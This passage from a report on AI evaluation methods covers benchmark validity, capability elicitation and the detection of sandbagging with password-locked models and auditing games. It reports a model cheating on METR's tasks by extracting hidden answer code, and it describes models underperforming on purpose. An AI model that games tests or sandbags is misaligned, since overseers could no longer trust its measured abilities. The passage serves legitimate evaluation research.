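|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Studying how people can supervise models that know more than they do | 0.78 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
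| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than a typical capability benchmark did with another. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The two parts of BBQ gave opposite results, so readers learn very little from a "BBQ score" unless the developer names the part.

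When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence of progress on safety in particular. Suppose a developer's new model scores 70 on TruthfulQA, up from 60, and other models of the same general capability average 69. Only one point of that ten-point gain could be due to the developer's work on truthfulness. Comparing models of equal capability, or the same model before and after the safety training, measures that work more fairly.

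The correlation does not prove that the benchmark is invalid. Truthfulness depends partly on knowledge, so even a perfect test of it would favour more capable models. The correlation also depends on which models are tested. The 26 models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and such a wide range tends to raise a correlation. The same benchmark could correlate much less with capability among models of similar capability, or among models trained differently.

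A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero with everything. A good test of hazardous knowledge should produce a strongly negative correlation, as WMDP does, because more capable models know more about most subjects, including dangerous ones.

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers extract a dominant factor from benchmark results, as they do to compute *C*, they mostly recover the size of the models rather than their capability. Kearns proposes a two-stage statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, and those capabilities produce the scores with some measurement error. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted performance on new benchmarks better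 than an earlier method that also estimates capabilities from benchmark scores but doesn't account for measurement error. Ren and colleagues' data are consistent with Kearns's argument, since TruthfulQA scores correlate at 0.83 with the amount of computing used in training. Whether *C* measures capability or size, training a bigger model would probably raise TruthfulQA scores without any work on safety.

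Ren and colleagues also suggest that safety researchers should put less effort into properties that improve with scale and more into those that do not. This conclusion is easier to dispute, because the correlation describes only how the models rank. A property can improve with scale, and even the best model may still fall short of what a hospital or a bank needs.

Later work by Desai and colleagues supports the basic finding. In their data, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. Their main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

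### Faults in published benchmarks

*Contamination* occurs when a model is trained on benchmark items or close copies of them. Models did markedly worse on new problems that researchers wrote in the style of GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Contamination can be accidental, because popular benchmarks are copied all over the internet. Developers also keep training methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so a model can become specialised in a benchmark without being trained on its items.

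Comparing scores on public and private items gives a direct check. In the web-shop example, a model might solve 85 percent of the 150 public items and 70 percent of the 50 private ones. With so few private items, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so a 15-point gap is suspicious but not conclusive. To detect smaller gaps, designers have to hold back more items. They can also generate new ones by computer for each test, if the property being measured allows it.

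*Wrong answer keys* are common even in carefully made benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, which human developers had screened for quality. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models are especially likely to fail problems with broken tests. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, were faulty, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could have scored only 84 percent.

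OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the official fix will pass a test that wrongly rejects every other correct fix, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

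Difficult questions are especially prone to errors because few people can check the answers. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. Epoch keeps most of the problems private, which protects them from contamination but also means fewer outsiders can spot mistakes. A private benchmark therefore needs more internal checking than a public one.

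Errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort some measurements more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If the key was wrong, an agent that confidently gave a correct solution would lose the mark and also look overconfident. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

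*Prompt-format sensitivity* means that a model's score changes with the wording or layout of a question even when the meaning stays the same. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, for the models and tests that both studies included. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of the tests but only 0.25 on the other four, which had models write free-form answers and required an exact match to the key. HELM had shown its models worked examples first, while Desai and colleagues gave only instructions, so the models probably formatted their answers differently.

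Agents are also sensitive to wording. The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models and found that agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded a request. Testers can write each item in several ways and report how much the score varies. They can also check first whether a model can produce the required format, and let it try again if it gets only the format wrong.

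A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates the better models. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. Saturation is a particular problem when developers rely on low scores for reassurance. If a model solves nearly all the web-shop items, developers can no longer use the benchmark to claim that the model lacks the skill, and evaluators need harder items to find out how far the skill extends.

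Scores can also level off well below 100 percent, either because the remaining items are hard or because their answer keys are wrong. Scores alone don't distinguish the two causes, so evaluators have to inspect the items that the best models still fail. OpenAI chose the 138 problems for its audit this way.

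## Measuring the most a model can do

A benchmark score records what a model did with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. To estimate the most the model can do, evaluators have to keep improving that set-up, a process called elicitation. METR (2024) published guidelines for elicitation, but called them informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has its own checklist, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers who use the checklist set a baseline, run a pilot study and record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

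### Choosing the actor, the model and the tasks

Testers begin elicitation by deciding whose resources to imitate. In the web-shop benchmark, for example, a model has to exploit 200 known flaws in shop software. A teenager with a chatbot subscription might type a few prompts and give up, while a criminal group with one good programmer could build a scaffold and spend a few thousand dollars. A state could do all of that and also retrain the model, if it stole the weights. AISI separates actors by their elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The choice of actor limits every later step, because help that the actor could not get will raise the measured score without raising the risk from that actor.

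The testers then need a version of the model whose refusals do not hide its ability. METR counts a refusal on ethical grounds as an easily fixed failure, because a little further training would probably remove it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the finished model and a "railfree" version. The main drawback of such a version is that somebody has to keep it secure, because it will help with anything. Its results also overstate the risk from people who can only use the released model and can't get past its guardrails. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and which methods they used to bypass them.

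Testers also have to divide the test items into separate sets before they start tuning. If they adjust a prompt until the model does well on certain items and then report the score on those same items, the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for free exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. For the web-shop benchmark, that could mean 5 items for exploration, 145 for tuning and the 50 private items for the final score.

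### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Improving the prompt is the easiest way to get more out of a model. Testers can remove ambiguities, ask the model to plan before it acts, or change the layout. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, cites a 2023 study in which subtle formatting changes moved the scores of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. But a prompt overstates the risk when it contains knowledge that a criminal would lack, such as a security expert's advice on which file to look at.

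Tools and a scaffold let the model act on its ideas and see the results. METR's minimum is room to reason step by step, a command line that shows the output of commands, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. AISI also tries having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Building all this takes skilled engineers, so test results from a good scaffold overstate what a novice working alone could do with the model, at least until somebody publishes a similar scaffold.

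After each round of changes, the testers read the transcripts and sort the failures. METR uses three categories:

- *Spurious failures* have a simple fix that works on nearly any task. The software might have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might have submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
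- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less will cause mistakes elsewhere.

Testers try to reduce all three on the tuning items. On the final items, they may correct only the spurious failures and any tradeoffs they decided beforehand to correct. METR suggests that testers can recognise a spurious failure caused by the model's habits if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it.

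METR lets testers correct for spurious failures either by fixing the problem and rerunning the affected items or by counting those items as successes. The choice affects the score. Suppose the model solves 12 of the 50 final web-shop items, and 6 of its 38 failures are spurious. If 4 of those 6 succeed when rerun, the score is 16 out of 50 (32 percent), while counting all 6 as successes gives 18 (36 percent). Rerunning is slower but less likely to overestimate ability, because a model that gets past a formatting error may still fail at the next step. METR acknowledges that its method will overestimate ability if testers treat real failures as spurious.

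### The computing budget

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt. A higher cap gives an agent more time to explore, notice mistakes and start again. A single attempt can still be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about \$10 on average and always less than \$60. Evaluations become expensive because they involve running many tasks several times each.

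Irregular proposes choosing the budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 attempts at \$10 each produce 5 successes, each success costs \$200. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

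The lowest point on this curve is a sensible budget for simulating a criminal who wants value for money, but it doesn't show the most the model can do. Larger budgets may bring new successes at a higher price, which a state might pay. A score from a huge budget overstates the present risk from poorer actors, although falling prices may let them afford the same budget later.

### Repeated attempts

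Testers can also let a model try a task many times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. Let *p* be the chance of success on one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@*k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A model that fails 98 percent of the time on a single attempt will therefore probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

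The 64 percent matters only if the actor can recognise a success. A criminal with 50 candidate exploits can run each one on a private copy of the shop software and see which works. A novice with 50 different laboratory procedures may have to try them all to find the one that works, which could take years. If the novice picks one at random, the chance of success is still 2 percent. Failed attempts can also have consequences, such as alerting the owner of a live shop.

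*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist from an online forum, recommends giving the model many attempts when this matches the threat being tested, as in coding. For other cases, it mentions two weaker techniques, best-of-*n*, where a scoring method picks one of several answers, and self-consistency, which takes the most common answer. Both produce a single answer, but neither shows the actor whether it is right.

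In practice, testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeed. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The formula's curve flattens as *p* rises, so an overestimate of *p* raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. An unbiased estimator avoids this by taking every possible group of *k* attempts from the *n* and finding the share that contain at least one success:

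pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and *n* must be at least *k*. The bottom of the fraction counts all the groups, and the top counts those containing only failures.

With 2 successes in 100 attempts and *k* = 50, the estimator gives about 75 percent, compared with 64 percent from the simple substitution. The estimate is higher because the estimator has to be right on average across many such experiments. If the true rate is 2 percent, about 13 percent of them will produce no successes and an estimate of zero, so the others have to come out higher to compensate. Because a single estimate is so uncertain, testers should collect many more than *k* attempts when they can.

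Evaluators also have to calculate pass@*k* for each task separately and then average the results. Suppose a model succeeds 4 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. With 50 attempts per task, it will solve about 43 percent of the tasks. Calculating pass@50 from its average success rate of 2 percent would give 64 percent.

### Further training

Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on chosen examples, can bring out skills that prompts do not. METR recommends fine-tuning the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses its tools and keeps working towards a goal. Testers need access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, along with good examples of the work. The examples must differ enough from the test that they don't teach the model the skill being measured. The result overstates the risk from anyone who can't fine-tune the model.

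### When to stop

Testers should decide when to stop before they see any results, because a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to stop early and a researcher who wants a striking finding has a reason to continue. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they receive the model.

Under METR's rule, testers work on the tuning tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure. They must also address either all the major types of failure, or the five most important types if fixing those only reveals new ones. Once the set-up is settled, they run the final tasks. METR expected a small, experienced team to do this within about a month.

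Several signs can show that the process went wrong. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones suggests that the testers fitted their methods too closely to the tuning tasks. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score falls after testers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence that somebody is gaming the evaluation. METR also advises trying the whole procedure first on a well-understood model, and perhaps on a "password-locked" one, which developers have trained to perform below its ability until it receives a password.

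At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, though one may exist. METR accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find a large improvement within a week, so it recommends having a second team try.

### How much elicitation raises scores

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the benefits of different techniques in one unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. A technique's gain is how many times as much computing developers would have needed in training to reach the same benchmark score without it. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train,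 so the gain was more than 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | The same |
| Showing the model a few solved examples | More than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
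| An agent scaffold | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times as much |
| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times as much |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains apply only to particular kinds of task, so a gain of 20 from a calculator does not make a model as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the computing. These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers train current models to reason step by step and use tools, so testers who add those techniques today should expect much smaller gains.

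The best recent evidence concerns the computing budget. In a joint study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

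AISI later extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. *More compute, more capability*, also from AISI, reports how the token limit affects a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI uses the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation and is less certain than the direction of the change.

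Low token budgets reduce models' scores most on long tasks, which need more tokens. No model that AISI tested with a budget below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Low budgets also distort comparisons over time, because newer models generally gain more from extra computing. Over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

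Extra compute improves scores only on some tasks. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work, for instance by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the testing protocol can make scores level off before a model reaches its limit. For example, more tokens may help an agent a great deal if it can save its notes, but not at all if it can't. Evaluators should therefore report how scores change with budget, along with the protocol they used. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

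### How much effort is enough

Google DeepMind's position on whether elicitation has a natural end differs from the one in a proposed safety argument for cyber risks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's view that no clear boundary separates enough elicitation from too little. They call it naive to argue that if testers can't cause harm with a model, outsiders can't either, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving testers advantages an attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

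In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) match the effort put into elicitation to the threat. Limited elicitation may be enough if the concern is an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, they want testers to use the best techniques available, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Testers would repeat the elicitation until spurious failures disappear and further effort brings diminishing returns, and ideally until nobody knows of an approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.

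The two positions are more similar than they appear, since Google DeepMind also judges elicitation by what a motivated bad actor could achieve. Naming an actor gives testers a target, but someone still has to estimate that actor's skill, patience and money. A tester imitating a criminal group can justify a budget of \$5,000, but can't prove that the group wouldn't spend more. Goemans and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a state might use a private database of software flaws to fine-tune a model better than any tester could. They suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for such advantages. Davidson and colleagues likewise propose a "safety buffer" to allow for techniques not yet invented.

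When planning a test, the more useful rule is to match the testers' effort to what a particular actor might make, because other people can check the resulting claim. Developers do not always do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy 50 percent on this point. The policy listed prompts, fine-tuning and agent tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but did not link them to the effort an attacker might make.

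### What counts as a success

Even after thorough elicitation, the score depends on which runs the testers count as successes. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an extreme example. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length here is the time a person needs to complete the task, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

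To find the horizon, testers fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* = *h*, the chance is exactly one half. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the tasks no longer fix the point where the curve crosses one half, and the estimate becomes very uncertain.

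GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The treatment of those runs changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
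|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task three times and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats the other four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if the testers count cheating as failure, 50 percent if they discard the cheating runs, and 70 percent if they count cheating as success. The horizon would be below 20 hours under the first method and above 20 hours under the third.

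A tendency to cheat thus changed a measure of ability, as it did in the o1 agent's run on RE-Bench. METR's standard rule counts the cheating runs as failures, which may underestimate the model's ability, while counting them as successes may overestimate it. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

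METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks. That judgement rests partly on information from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to concern confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it.

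A better measurement would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines allow testers to change and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if the task has a clear bug or people now find it significantly easier. Without a restriction like this, a developer could lower a worrying score by calling inconvenient successes spurious. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help too.

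Whether cheating should count also depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the claim is about software engineering, stealing the answer doesn't show whether the model could have written the program. But an unexpected route to customer data is a success when the claim is about theft from web shops, because a criminal would not care how the model got in.

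## Checking whether a low score hides ability

A model that solves only 5 of the 50 private web-shop items may simply lack the skill, but weak elicitation, refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could produce the same score. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal because it is strategic and depends on the context. Each pair of causes calls for a different observation:

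| Possible causes | Observation that would tell them apart |
|---|---|
| Lack of ability or weak elicitation | Better prompts, tools or budgets that don't teach the skill raise the score only if the model already had the ability |
| Lack of ability or refusal | A version that does not refuse solves the items only if the model had the ability |
| Lack of ability or sandbagging | A sandbagging model improves sharply after a change that gives no help with the task |
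| Weak elicitation or refusal | Transcripts show failed attempts in one case and declined requests in the other |
| Weak elicitation or sandbagging | With the same tools and budget, a sandbagging model does worse only in certain contexts, such as a test of dangerous skills |
| Refusal or sandbagging | A refusing model declines openly, while a sandbagging model submits wrong answers as if it had tried |

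Weak elicitation and sandbagging are the hardest causes of a low score to tell apart, because better elicitation can raise the score in both cases. Prompt wording also affects the scores of models that aren't sandbagging.

### Hiding a known ability

Evaluators can't check their methods on an ordinary model, because nobody knows its true ability. Researchers therefore hide an ability in a model themselves and test whether an evaluator can recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the standard design:

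1. Collect answers to the same questions from a strong model and a weak one.
2. Train a model to give the strong answer when the prompt contains a password and the weak answer when it doesn't.
3. Test the model with and without the password, to confirm that it still has the ability and normally hides it.
4. Try to recover the ability without using the password.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the gap recovered,

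(*e* − *l*) / (*p* − *l*),

where *l* is the locked score, *p* the score with the password and *e* the score after elicitation. If a model scores 20 percent when locked, 70 percent with the password and 60 percent after elicitation, the evaluator has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80 percent.

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on the multiple-choice exam MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a full solution contains much more information than a one-letter answer. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

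The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, scores stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that may be better than every available expert. Evaluators who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but did much worse in mathematics when the locked model's answers were so poor that there was little to reward.

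*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation techniques on password-locked models. The comparison favoured fine-tuning, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Prompting could also recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adds a fixed amount to a model's activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues also made some of the locked models harder to unlock through *circuit-breaking*, further training that disrupts the activations whenever the password is missing.

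### An auditing game with ten models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested two different tasks, recovering a hidden ability and identifying which models are hiding one. A red team of three or four people prepared the models, and a blue team of similar size tried to identify the sandbagging ones while a referee enforced the rules. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

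The trial game and the final game each had five models, two sandbagging and three benign. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. Benign models were allowed to have odd habits, but their training was not allowed to lower their scores by more than 5 points on any test in the game.

The red team made only a token effort in the trial game. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one sandbagging model by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones. The final game was much harder. The blue team first had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then 80 more with permission. Its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging were:

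| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging: imitated a much smaller model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging: underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes changed language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign: a small model with extra layers that made it look larger | 95% | 95% |

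The blue team classified one model correctly before training and two afterwards. The percentages may exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model and at most 50 percent for a benign one.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model, while the benign models' habits looked suspicious. Yew, for example, was a padded copy of the blue team's trusted reference model. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it treated Yew's ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.

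Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and some raised the scores of benign models as much as those of sandbagging models. Probes for deception did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the Cedar result.

In the training phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on one transcript of a stronger model solving an item from the same test. This fully recovered Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points when the researchers tried it after the game. Other kinds of training were less useful. Training the models not to refuse did not raise any model's score, and training on one test to recover performance on another worked for Cedar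 but not for Oak.

Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Several models reached nearly 100 percent at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because the opponent always made the same replies and a model could repeat the demonstrated moves. The size of the gain was misleading even for a sandbagging model. Oak's score rose 35 points, compared with only 13 when it received its password, so some of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the lock.

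Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on the task being evaluated, which corrects for both sandbagging and weak elicitation. This is a sensible way to measure how capable a model is, but it doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging, which matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust it elsewhere.

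Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often these methods fail. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The researchers tried further methods, including adding random noise to the weights, after they knew which models were sandbagging, so any success with these is weak evidence that a blue team would have won.

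### Recovering ability through activations

Two methods from 2026 use a model's activations to recover hidden ability. Le and colleagues' method, *reference-grafting*, compares average activations when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms. The difference gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1. If *h* is the model's current activation, the method replaces it with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*,

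where *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and *t* is the corresponding value when the model answers honestly. In one small model, that value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about three-fifths of the way, then rose sharply. Le and colleagues think this explains why steering had failed, since adding a fixed amount may not move the value far enough.

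They compared grafting with fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using multiple-choice science questions. Grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent. A figure above 100 means the model scored higher than it did with its password. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 99 and 94 percent for two versions of Mistral but only 44 percent for a Gemma model.

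The comparison favors grafting, because Le and colleagues measured the honest activations with the password in place. An evaluator wouldn't have the password, and without it grafting recovered only about 28 percent. Fine-tuning needs correct answers rather than a password, and those are often easier to obtain. Both grafting and fine-tuning failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89 percent when the researchers looked only at the model's choice of letter. However, much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35 percent.

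Niyigaba and colleagues worked with attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. They measured which heads' outputs vary together, and found that heads in the same group were less closely connected when a model was sandbagging. They then trained a few added parameters on the heads that had changed most, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole model. Both methods used four correct demonstrations. The models had no password and underperformed because a prompt told them to. Their percentage scores on MMLU were:

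| Model | Told to underperform | Five solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 (a cheaper, partial form) | 76.8 |

Training selected heads produced modestly higher average scores than fine-tuning and much more consistent results. Across repeated runs on Qwen3, the standard deviation was 1.3 points, compared with 19.3 for fine-tuning. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better than either method on Qwen3 but made Mistral perform worse.

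On the password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, training selected heads brought accuracy to about 52 percent, while full fine-tuning reached only 28 percent on one model and 18 percent on the other. These fine-tuning results seem to contradict Le and colleagues' findings, though a shortage of demonstrations may explain much of the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Solved examples in the prompt again did well, reaching 58 and 51 percent. For the honest comparison, Niyigaba and colleagues started the model's reply with a phrase committing it to the correct answer instead of using the password.

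They also checked whether their signal just reflected refusal. In Mistral and Qwen3, a prompt telling the model never to answer reduced the connections within groups by at most 0.18 percentage points, while sandbagging reduced them by 0.31 to 1.66 points. This difference helps evaluators tell sandbagging from refusal, but only when they have honest behaviour to compare with.

### Whether locked models are a fair test

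Models that researchers train to underperform may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without being trained to. A password-locked model has learned a simple rule about a password, and its training has also made the strong answers easy to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence that the origin of the lock matters, since small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

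Le and colleagues tested a somewhat more natural case by rewarding models for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95 to 101 percent of the gap on multiple-choice questions, but it failed in three of four usable runs when they trained a model to underperform in free-form answers. A direction measured in models prompted to underperform also recovered almost nothing in password-locked models, so a method that works on one kind of sandbagging may not work on another.

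Detection could be easier in real cases. Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned directly when to underperform, while a model that had to work out when to do so might reveal this in its written reasoning. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without explicit instructions, but neither 2026 study tested its method on such a case.

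Locked models are therefore most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers hid themselves, it is not good enough to support a claim that a model lacks an ability, but recovering the hidden ability is only a minimum test.

### Investigating an unexpectedly low score

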